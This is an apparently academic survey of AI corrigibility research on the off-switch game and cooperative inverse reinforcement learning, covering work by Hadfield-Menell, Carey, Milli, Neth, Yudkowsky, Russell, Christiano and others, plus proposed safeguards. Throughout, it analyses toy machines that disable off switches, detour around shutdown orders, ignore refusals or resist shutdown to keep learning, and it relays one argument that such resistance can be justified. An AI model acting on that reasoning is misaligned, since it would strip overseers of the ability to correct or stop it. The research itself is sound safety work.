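In general, deferring to a rational person is worth the average, over the possible cases, of the larger of U and 0. That is never less than the machine would get by making the same choice in every case, and it is strictly more whenever the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Even a machine that is 99% sure she wants the light should wait, because waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.7.

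The result holds only if her decision depends on U. A power cut that stopped the machine at random would carry no information about the tree, so the machine would do better to protect itself against power cuts.

#### The same game with a value missing

Now suppose the machine has never considered that someone might love a tree. Its second hypothesis is that she hardly cares about the light, which makes felling worth 2 instead of −20. Acting is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Deferring to a rational person is also worth 8.4, since she would let the machine go ahead under either hypothesis. The machine is therefore indifferent between disabling the switch and leaving it alone.

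Any chance of human error makes deferring worth less than acting. If she mistakenly stops a good action 5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.95 × 8.4 = 7.98, compared with 8.4 for acting. The machine therefore fells the tree without asking, and she loses 20 if she does love it.

This machine doesn't know whether felling is worth 10 or 2, but it is certain that felling is good, and it would defer only if it were uncertain about that. Running to the switch wouldn't help her much, because a sensible person would allow the felling under either hypothesis, so the machine would conclude that she had made a mistake. With −20 in its prior, it would have deferred even to someone who wrongly stopped almost half of all good actions, but without −20, any chance of such a mistake is enough for it not to defer.

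Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a machine is certain of U, deferring to the person is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Misspecified learners tend to develop false certainty, which therefore also removes their reason to accept correction.

For a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they give a formula for how much it gains by deferring:

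Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and its slope π′ measures how strongly her decision depends on U. C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with her reliability. The second is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random. A car driving a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty (a small σ²), and the toddler's decisions barely depend on U, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

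A designer could try to make the machine defer more by setting σ² higher than the evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, this lowers the value the machine produces, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. It also wouldn't make the machine whose prior includes only the values 10 and 2 defer, unless the designer gave some probability to values below zero.

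### Carey's four scenarios

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, moved the error into the reward function. His example is abstract, but the same garden can illustrate it with new numbers. The machine can trim the hedge, which is worth 1, or cut down the tree, which is worth 2 if the person doesn't care about the tree and −50 if she loves it. Both possibilities are equally likely. She tells the machine what to do, and it decides whether to comply.

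One machine in ten has a sign error in its code that makes it count her love of the tree as a reason to fell it. This machine calculates that felling is worth 2 if she doesn't care about the tree and 54 if she loves it. It can correctly learn that she loves the tree, but then it fells the tree for that reason. The machine is faulty and she loves the tree in 5% of cases, which produces an expected loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since the pair can never gain more than 2, no way of giving orders leaves her better off than having no machine.

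Carey then adds an off switch and compares the results with four conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Each condition fails in at least one scenario:

| Scenario | What happens | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| She can order a shutdown once the machine reaches the tree, but it decides whether to obey | The faulty machine ignores her | The machine has an incentive to shut down when she presses the button |
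| The machine has to obey that order, but can fell the tree from a spot where she can't give it | The faulty machine goes to that spot | The machine has no incentive to prevent her from pressing the button, and builds other machines only if they obey shutdown orders too |
| Designers add a large reward for shutting down | Every machine shuts itself down, including those that work properly | The machine has no incentive to press its own button |
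| Designers make shutdown worth as much as the machine expects from carrying on, and avoiding the button brings a tiny benefit | The faulty machine avoids the button | The same two conditions as in the second scenario |

The second scenario would have worked without the detour. If the machine had to pass the place where she can stop it, she could always order the hedge and shut down any machine that headed for the tree. She would get 1 from each of the nine machines in ten that work and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. The faulty machine takes the detour because it knows she occasionally makes mistakes and might stop it from doing what it considers excellent work.

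The fourth scenario uses a simple version of utility indifference, a proposal by Stuart Armstrong. This version narrowly fails. If avoiding the button had slightly lowered the machine's utility, it would have accepted shutdown and the human would again have averaged 0.9. But the machine might find a use for the parts of its off switch, and avoiding the button would then slightly raise its utility. Carey also considers keeping the machine exactly indifferent at all times, but then its preferences often don't determine what it does.

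The theorem about the off-switch game doesn't apply to these cases because it assumes that the machine has correct beliefs about the person's reward. With the sign error, no value of θ gives felling its true worth of −50, so the prior contains no grain of truth. Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same failures and that a wrong discount rate could cause related ones. He chose the sizes of the loss and the error rate, so the scenarios show that the failures are possible but not how common they would be. He concludes that an off switch should work even when the rest of the design is wrong, for example through a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately.

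### Missing features and disobedience

Ordinary modelling errors can also make a machine harder to correct. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), a person gives a machine an order each round. The machine estimates from all her orders so far how much she cares about each feature of the world, then takes the action that is best by that estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

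If the machine's model of a person is right, acting on its estimate of what she wants is never worse on average than blind obedience, and it is better if she makes mistakes. For example, if she wants the quickest route but sometimes names a slower one, she gains from a machine that takes the quickest anyway. The machine can do better than blind obedience only by disobeying. As it learns more, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her.

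Milli and colleagues then simulated machines with the wrong list of features. Machines that lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a machine that simply obeyed. Machines with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right list, and still reached the largest possible advantage over simple obedience in the end. A machine of this kind follows an order only if some θ it considers would make that order the best choice, so when a feature is missing, more of the person's orders look like mistakes. This gives designers another reason to prefer a larger Θ.

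They also tested a way for the machine to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and records whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence. A machine that picks the θ under which the data are most probable should almost always follow an order in that case, because some θ nearly always explains a single order. If the machine often would have disobeyed, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and barely worsened them when none were.

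Carey objects that the check detects only errors that lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the machine's model of the world treats two different actions as one, and the machine always performs the worse version. After watching the person choose the better version ten times, it records ten correct predictions and still performs the worse one. In Carey's most troubling case, the better version is shutting down, and the machine does something else instead.

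### When a correct prior is not enough

Neth (2025) found in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that deference can fail even when the prior includes the truth. In his example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for a woman named Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preference, because Rob then avoids booking in the 10% of cases where she would dislike the hotel.

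Alice might misspeak, though, or be deceiving herself about what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob's prior includes the possibility that Alice dislikes the hotel and gives it a fair chance, but Rob still books without asking.

Neth points out that deferring differs from learning. A machine that could hear the answer and then decide for itself would never lose by listening. But at an error rate of 2%, the probability that Alice wants the hotel is still about 16% after she has refused it, and booking is worth 2.8 on average, so Rob would book the room anyway. Ignoring her refusal may be sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable, but dangerous if it isn't. Designers turned to the off-switch game because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and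 Neth's example shows that deference also requires a good prior, which is presumably just as hard to write down.

Neth adds that a machine may not value information at all. The theorem assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic machine would have to allow for errors in its own reasoning. Neth doesn't estimate how often these problems would prevent a shutdown. He argues that a single irreversible failure could be enough, and that the burden is on CIRL's defenders to show that failures would be rare.

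The original game also ends after one decision. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that a machine that shuts down in a longer game loses every later chance to learn and help. In the tree example, suppose the machine expects its future help to be worth F, and its owner will never restart it after a shutdown. Deferring is then worth 8 + 0.8F, and acting is worth 4 + F. If F exceeds 20, even a machine with the right prior and a perfectly rational owner will cut down the tree without asking.

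#### What the person cannot see

The machine may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that writes code to delete some files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

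| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code it wrote. If her computer runs version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If it runs 2.0, the code is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Their average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code at once and asks only about new-style code, because she then knows that any code she is asked about is new-style, and she agrees only if her computer runs 2.0.

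A machine with correct beliefs can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. If she knows everything the machine knows, it can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that giving her more information, short of everything the machine knows, can make it defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who knows only the first digit of her version number does best with an assistant that always asks. If she learns the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about only one kind of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send her a short message before she decides can also reduce how often it asks.

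Bypassing the person is a benefit in these games because the payoffs match her preferences. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person prefers, in which case the plan with the highest payoff can be bad for her. She may find it hard to tell which case she is in, because the machine goes ahead without asking in both.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. If the machine can find out from old letters whether she loves the tree, this strategy is worth 8, the same as deferring to someone who never errs and more than the 7.6 from deferring to someone who wrongly stops 5% of good actions.

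Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has defended. Suppose a machine is redesigning a garden. It started on a rose garden, saw its owner run for the switch, and concluded that she doesn't want roses. It now thinks she wants either vegetables or a lawn, with equal probability. Some invented numbers show its options:

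| What the machine does | If she wants vegetables | If she wants a lawn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants vegetables | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Lays a lawn | −4 | 10 | 3 |
| Does half of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shuts down and leaves the garden to her | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Resists shutdown, finds out what she wants, then does it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first four rows support deference. She is a worse gardener than the machine, but she knows which garden she wants, so shutting down is better than any guess or compromise. The last row defeats this argument, because the machine should resist if avoiding the switch and finding out what she wants lower the payoff by less than 4 in total.

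If a designer tried to remove the last row by making the machine believe that it can't learn any more by watching her, the machine would also lose its reason to shut down and leave the garden to her. It shuts down only because it expects her to make the garden she wants, and if her behaviour depends on her values in that way, the machine can learn from it.

The machine can stop deferring before it becomes certain. Once it expects no further evidence worth collecting, it maximises the average of its remaining hypotheses, as if that average were a fixed goal. It can foresee this while it is still learning, which gives it a reason to protect itself now. It should likewise resist if the designers want to replace its prior with one that would lead to different conclusions, because by its present standards it would then pursue the wrong goal.

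Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, and argue that otherwise it will never know which colour is right. It asks them, they say red, and it no longer needs them. The machine was uncertain and learned something true about human preferences, but all of its hypotheses included paperclips.

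### Whether the fault lies in the prior

Stuart Russell, one of CIRL's originators, objected to this example in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that a machine could become sure of such a terrible goal only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else. In that case, the example would add nothing to the familiar point that a machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

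One defender of the approach went further in 2022, arguing that a machine with the true values in its prior would be right to resist shutdown. In the garden example, if she wants vegetables or a lawn, the machine that resists leaves her with 10 and the machine that shuts down leaves her with 6. But suppose she wants the garden left wild, which the machine has never considered. She would still get 6 by her own efforts, while the machine's perfect lawn would be worth, say, −4 to her. The machine does the same calculation in both cases, but harms her only in the second, because its prior leaves out what she wants. On this account, the remaining problems are a wrong prior and the cost of keeping a machine's beliefs accurate when developers compete to build machines that act effectively.

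The reply requires the prior to include the true values, but the machine must also have the right model of the human, and the true values must be identifiable. Otherwise, the machine may run out of useful evidence while still giving substantial weight to the wrong values. In *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a contributor who doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling still agrees that uncertainty matters only while the machine has something left to learn.

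Paul Christiano accepted the logic of the reply but thought it missed why researchers wanted corrigibility. Many expect the prior to be wrong, or that no available data would identify human values, and they hoped a correctable machine would let them avoid solving that problem. If corrigibility comes only from uncertainty about values, it works reliably only when somebody has written a prior that leads to the right answer, which is when people need it least. He considers fully updated deference a good argument for this narrower conclusion.

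Christiano also suggests that a machine might learn that people want to be able to correct it, and treat this as one of their preferences. Its owner's wish to have the final say over her garden would then be part of θ, and the machine would still have a reason to obey her after it had learned all her other preferences. He thinks ordinary methods of learning preferences might work well enough for this, though then uncertainty about the reward may not be what solves the main problems. The prior would still have to include this preference, and a household machine whose θ covers only the state of the garden couldn't represent it.

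#### Whether learning first is harmless

Russell's other objection concerns the last row of the table. Continuing to watch people is an action, and people may object to it, for instance if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is certain that its owner would allow it to continue, it should ask her, just as it should ask about the tree. So it would resist shutdown to keep learning only if learning were guaranteed to be harmless, and Russell sees nothing to worry about in that case.

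This answer works for a machine with the right prior, but a machine can judge harm only by the hypotheses it has. If it assigns zero probability to a person disliking being watched, it can be certain that watching her is harmless when it isn't, and then it has no reason to ask.

#### A target without building instructions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has worked on assistance games, doesn't think an ideal assistant needs to accept every shutdown. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents who care about the toddler won't act on the wish. He also doesn't mind that the machine eventually acts on a fixed goal, because a machine with the right prior and human model would take great care to learn the goal first. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them to learn one more fact about human values would take a millionth of its time. That would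 be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the remaining years.

This calculation depends heavily on how far ahead the machine plans. If it plans only a year ahead, a millionth of that time is about half a minute.

Shah's own reservation is that assistance games describe what people want from a machine without explaining how to build one. Developers now get capable systems by training neural networks. Training constrains how a network behaves on the training examples, but many different networks could meet that constraint, and only some would track their uncertainty about what people want. He would be keener on the approach if capable machines came from explicit planning or search. He also worries that its safety margins may be narrow, since a small error in the human model could lead to a disastrously wrong goal, although he notes that machines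 would have a great deal of evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

### What a correct prior would settle

Much of this dispute would disappear if the prior contained the true values, the human model were right and the evidence could identify those values. Yudkowsky grants that a machine with a perfect rule for learning values would do what people want, but he adds that it still wouldn't let anyone switch it off or edit the rule. Shah finds that acceptable in a perfect assistant. Yudkowsky worries that the designers might have missed a line of code and that the machine would then prevent them from adding it. They could agree on the mathematics and still disagree about whether anyone should switch on a machine that allows no second attempt.

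The practical obstacles described by Neth and by Garber and colleagues would also remain, because a machine with the right prior can still mishear a refusal or have information its owner lacks. Some of Carey's worries would remain too, since a machine with a perfect prior over values can still confuse two actions if its model of the world is wrong.

If the prior doesn't contain the true values, the dispute is mostly about how much people would lose. Russell suggests that a slightly wrong goal may be good enough. If people get at least 99.9% of the value they would have had from a machine with the right goal, that is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. This is hard to dispute as he states it, because he defines the size of the error by how much value people lose. But a goal that leaves out a single thing people value can look almost right and still have terrible results, as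 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Yudkowsky expects errors of this kind. He thinks that with any rule we can currently write down, even after the machine has learned everything useful, its average goal would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

According to Christiano, Russell accepts that inferring human goals may stay hard even with unlimited data, but thinks cognitive science may keep pace with AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough for the machines of the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. Neither he nor Russell has a measurement that would settle the question.

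## Designs for a machine whose prior may lack the true values

Nobody can measure in advance how wrong a prior over human values is, so several researchers have designed machines that should do less harm when it is wrong. The dishwasher example is a good test of these designs. A person minds noise at night, but none of the machine's hypotheses includes noise, and the machine plans to run the dishwasher at midnight.

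### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Bayes' rule alone doesn't reveal when every hypothesis fits poorly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) detects this using β, which measures how reliably a person acts on her values, θ. Designers usually fix β, but in this method the machine infers it together with θ. A high β fits best when some θ explains her actions. If she is acting on something the machine has never considered, her actions look careless under every θ, so the machine infers a low β.

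In the driving example, a person who cares about safety takes route A on 60% of days, while the comfort hypothesis with β = 1 predicts 80%. Lowering β moves the prediction towards 50%, and at β = 0.29 it reaches 60%. The machine then predicts her choices well but wrongly infers that she wants comfort and chooses carelessly. The low β is the only sign of the error, and it would also appear if she really did want comfort and chose carelessly, or if she barely cared which route she took. In this model a larger θ has the same effect as a higher β, so Bobu and colleagues fix the size of θ, which makes weak preferences show up as a low β.

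The machine also needs a rule for what to do when β is low. It can stop and ask what she means, or ignore the action it can't explain and carry on. If it keeps planning with its full belief, it comes close to ignoring her, because at β = 0 her action is equally likely under every θ and leaves the belief about θ unchanged. If she pauses the dishwasher at midnight, a machine that asks may find out about the noise, while one that ignores her action will start the dishwasher again.

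#### The robot experiments

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's θ covered three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far the cup stayed from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right θ with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its belief spread over every θ at the lowest values of β.

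In a further experiment, people pushed the arm while it was moving, and the robot had to respond almost at once. Inferring θ and β together would have taken too long, so the robot estimated β from the push alone:

β ≈ k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight the person gives to her own effort. Pushing the cup straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table, so β is high. If she twists the cup upright and it happens to sink a little, she has used far more force than the sinking required, so β is low. The robot then estimates the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and learns less from it if that probability is low.

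Twelve people tested this robot against one with a fixed β. When their corrections concerned a missing feature, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the path they had been told to teach (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants' ratings of the two robots differed significantly on whether the robot had learned things they hadn't meant to teach, but not on whether it had done the task as they wanted. These results are as expected, since the method can stop the robot from learning something false but can't supply the missing feature.

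To interpret its estimates of β, the robot needed examples of pushes that concerned a known feature and pushes that didn't. The experimenters could label these because they had told people what to correct. A machine in somebody's home would have to do without such labels or use labels from other people and tasks.

#### What escapes the check

Bobu and colleagues also repeated the demonstrations from a different starting position. Some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies now kept it away from the laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others took a short path past the laptop, and β stayed low for them.

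The check measures only how well a hypothesis predicts, so a false hypothesis that predicts well passes it. If the comfort hypothesis had predicted 62% instead of 80% in the driving example, the best β would be 0.83, which no designer would treat as an alarm, but the machine would still choose the road with the unguarded crossing. Carey's machine that confuses two actions would pass the check for the same reason.

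A larger Θ makes such errors harder to catch, because some θ will explain almost any single action. Bobu and colleagues expect that only a lot of varied input would reveal the problem, and they leave open how a machine should ask for it. The check can also raise false alarms. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's feature rewarded lowering it to table height immediately. One such demonstration left the robot unsure what the person wanted, though all 12 together were enough to identify the right θ.

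### Updating more slowly

A machine can also guard against false confidence by giving less weight to evidence. A tempered posterior raises the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × P(data | θ)^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the machine learns nothing. With η = 1, the expected log odds for comfort over speed after 100 of the driver's choices were 8.7, or odds of about 6,000 to 1. With η = 0.1 they are 0.87, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. If the new road were somewhat slower than her usual one, the machine would still have a reason to ask her before choosing it.

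With a fixed set of two hypotheses, tempering only makes the machine reach the same wrong answer more slowly. After 1,000 choices, the expected log odds are back at 8.7, and safety still has a probability of zero.

Tempering does help with the failure that Grünwald and van Ommen found, where mixtures of false hypotheses drew the posterior away from the best one, and they proposed it as the remedy. Under Bayes' rule, the score of an average is the logarithm of the average probability. Under a tempered rule it is

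(1/η) × ln(average of P(observation | θ)^η)

For small η, this is close to the average of the hypotheses' separate scores, so mixing them gains almost nothing. In the driving example, the even mixture of comfort and speed has a smaller error than comfort alone (0.105 nats) under Bayes' rule, but a larger one (0.133 nats) under the tempered score at η = 0.1.

Designers can't know in advance how small η should be, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose it from the data. They try several values of η, measure how well hypotheses drawn at random from each resulting posterior would have predicted every next observation, and keep the value that does best. This worked well on their regression data, but it may not work as well for inferring a person's values, because a hypothesis can predict her choices and still be wrong about what she wants.

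If the prior does contain the true hypothesis, tempering makes the machine learn it more slowly. The upper bound on the machine's total excess error rises from ln(1/w) to ln(1/w)/η, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If w is one in a million, tempering with η = 0.1 raises the bound from 13.8 nats to 138.

### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, updates by Bayes' rule but is more careful about how it acts on its beliefs. It has a mentor, such as its owner, who can take over when it asks. At each step:

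1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a threshold c, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest value that any of these models gives. It chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. If the mentor would do better in that world than the cautious plan promises, by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. The mentor also acts if the cautious plan promises nothing at all.

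Suppose the machine in the attic example is 95% sure that its owner would be glad to have the space. Clearing the attic is worth 10 if the machine is right and −100 if the boxes are irreplaceable. The average is 4.5, so an ordinary machine would clear it. With c = 99%, both models count and the machine leaves the boxes alone. With c = 90%, only the first model counts and the machine clears the attic.

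#### What the proofs guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that the machine eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic machine probably won't cause anything that has never happened before.

Let E be any event that a program can recognize from the record of actions and observations, within limits on its running time and memory. Among the machine's models is a twin of the true one that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, the evidence can't separate the twins. If c is high enough, the twin stays among the models that count, so any plan that causes E at once has a lowest value of zero. The machine either finds a better plan or hands over to the mentor. The probability that the machine itself ever causes E for the first time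 is at most

(1 − c) / w,

where w is the prior weight of the twin. If w is one in a million, c = 95% gives no guarantee at all, and keeping the risk below 1% takes c = 99.999999%. A long period under the mentor's control beforehand would help, because it can raise the weights of the true model and its twin.

This is the most promising result so far for the dishwasher, because nobody has to name E in advance. If nobody has ever run the dishwasher after midnight, a sufficiently pessimistic machine probably won't be the first to do so, even though none of its designers thought of noise. But if the owner once ran it after midnight because of a party, that event has a precedent and the theorem no longer covers it. The theorem still covers more specific events, such as running it after midnight when there was no party, but the twin of a more specific event is likely to have a lower weight, which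 weakens the guarantee.

The theorem also concerns only who takes the final step. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. The machine learns to choose heads more than half the time, so an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the coin isn't fair. For a pessimistic enough machine, the theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that raises the observer's confidence above 99%, even though the machine's earlier choices brought it close to that level.

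#### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the machine's models of the world include the true environment and that its models of the mentor include the mentor's real policy. Cohen and Hutter point out that the assumption is harmless if the world models include every computable environment, but then nobody can run the machine. They have no practical algorithm except for very simple classes of models, and no bound on how long the machine takes to match its mentor.

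Cohen and Hutter's machine also sees its reward after every step. A designer could give a CIRL machine similar twins by adding, for each θ, a copy under which some event ruins everything. The machine could then account for the possibility of an unlisted harm, but Cohen and Hutter's proofs don't show that it would learn to do as well as its mentor without seeing the reward.

### Partial descriptions in place of a true hypothesis

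A complete model of a household would have to include the person, and perhaps the machine itself. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy present infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* as a way to learn without such a model. The learner's hypotheses describe only part of what happens and leave the rest unspecified.

Suppose a machine makes either tea or coffee each morning and earns 1 if the person drinks it. One partial hypothesis is that whenever the machine makes tea, she drinks it with probability at least 0.7. The hypothesis doesn't restrict how likely she is to drink coffee, and it allows the probability for tea to depend on the weather or on how the machine behaved last week, as long as it never falls below 0.7. Formally, a hypothesis gives each action a convex set of probability distributions, and the true distribution can be a different member of the set every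 round. The machine values an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, so under this hypothesis tea is worth 0.7 and coffee is worth 0.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) measures regret against that worst-case value. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the machine earns a long-run average of at least 0.7 without needing a full description of how she really behaves. If another true hypothesis guarantees 0.8, the average is at least 0.8.

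#### Learning from a prediction market

Bayes' rule can't weigh hypotheses that give no exact probabilities, so Appel and Kosoy use something like a prediction market. Each partial hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the machine's forecast when it falls outside the set the hypothesis allows. The algorithm chooses its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor reliably profits from large errors in the forecast. The total error is limited because that bettor's wealth can't exceed the fixed total. Another bettor profits when the forecast reward is higher than the reward the machine receives, which keeps the machine from staying too optimistic.

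With |H| hypotheses, the total error stays below ln(2|H|/δ), except with probability δ. For a million hypotheses and δ = 1%, the bound is 19.1, though this is on a different scale from the nats used above. As with Bayes' rule, adding hypotheses requires little extra data.

When the machine repeats a task with a fixed number of states and actions for T episodes, regret grows roughly as √T, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). If we ignore every other factor, the average regret per episode after a million episodes is about 0.001 instead of 0.01. But the algorithm isn't efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match it.

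Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working version for problems where each choice stands alone. It averages over hypotheses that have sensible prior weights and takes the worst case over those that don't. Its update rule differs from Bayes' rule. Suppose the machine's plan was worth 4 points in a situation that had a probability of one half, and the machine then learns that this situation won't occur. The rule keeps half of the 4 points as a fixed addition to the plan's score. Without those 2 points, the worst case could change once the machine ruled out the situation, and the machine might abandon a plan that had looked best from the start. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners in a test with this kind of uncertainty.

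#### Whether it can learn values it never observes

At least one useful partial hypothesis must still be true. If the person drinks the tea with probability 0.65, the hypothesis "at least 0.7" is false and its guarantee no longer holds. The designer can add "at least 0.6", and can always add the hypothesis that anything may happen, which can't be false but guarantees only the worst possible result. This requirement is much weaker than needing a complete and true model, because the designer can trade precision for safety.

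The demand is weaker only for the model of the world and of the person's behaviour. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the reward is a known function of the machine's action and observation, and in their version for repeated tasks it is part of the observation itself. So their bounds don't show that a machine can learn values when it never sees the reward. If the reward function ignores the dishwasher's noise, the machine can satisfy every bound and still run the dishwasher at midnight.

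A machine that treated θ in the same cautious way, planning for the worst set of values that fits the evidence, could end up never helping. If the human model is open enough, her true values and their exact opposite can explain the same behaviour. An action worth 5 to her under one is worth −5 under the other, so its worst case is never better than doing nothing. To avoid this, the machine needs assumptions about how values lead to behaviour, which infra-Bayesianism doesn't supply.

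### Learning without a prior

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the machine no hypotheses about values. A person and a machine play for T rounds, and each round has its own θ, which only the person sees. She acts, the machine responds, and both then see a reward between 0 and 1. The machine needs only its own list of possible actions, her action and the resulting reward.

A strategy for the machine is a codebook that gives one response to each of the human's actions. Given the codebook, she picks the entry that is best for her current θ. Adding an entry helps less when the codebook already has good ones. This property, called submodularity, lets an efficient algorithm find a codebook worth at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as much as the best one.

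The two players don't share a controller, so each has to learn separately. The person runs the algorithm that designs the whole codebook and acts as though the machine were already following it. The machine learns its half of the codebook by trial and error, with a separate learner for each of the person's actions. This works if the person rarely changes her plan and the machine adapts quickly when she does.

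Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair earns at least 63% of the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a shortfall of order T^(3/4), so the average shortfall goes to zero as T grows. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing changes of plan, the shortfall drops to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. RP = NP would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

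The guarantee does exclude some poor equilibria. In the kitchen, the best arrangement is worth 2 every evening and the bad one is worth 1. If the machine chose its task after seeing hers, the pair would eventually average at least 1.26 an evening, so they couldn't stay in the bad arrangement.

That could take a very long time. With ten actions on each side, the leading term of the bound is 100 × T^(3/4), times a logarithm and an unstated constant. Even without those two factors, the term exceeds the largest possible total reward until the pair have played 100 million rounds. A household machine would have to learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

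The larger obstacle for CIRL is that this machine learns from a reward it can observe. If making noise at midnight lowers the reward, the machine will learn to wait until morning without knowing what noise is. A CIRL machine can't observe its reward, which here depends on how much the person minded the noise. Her ratings could stand in for the reward, but then the machine could gain by misleading her about what it had done.

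The person also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, and her preferences in every round must be fixed before play begins. They can change from round to round, but not in response to anything the machine does, which excludes the machine that turns Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove basic limits on what anyone can learn if preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

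### A shutdown module outside the value model

For cases where everything else has failed, Carey proposes a small piece of code that watches for a shutdown command and overrides the rest of the machine. He prefers this to relying on a machine that accepts shutdown only because it is uncertain about values. Such a machine has to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and its programmers must have made no serious mistake in the approximations it uses to reason. Engineers might be able to verify the override code rigorously, which nobody can do for a prior over human values.

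The module would work only if the rest of the machine met three requirements, even with errors in its prior, its reward function or its list of actions:

- The module can override whatever the machine is doing.
- The machine has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The machine has some small incentive to keep it.

Engineers could check the first requirement by examining the module and its connections. The other two concern the goals of the rest of the machine, and those goals may be wrong. In Carey's scenarios, a faulty machine got around a shutdown order it had to obey, and rewards for shutting down were not a reliable fix.

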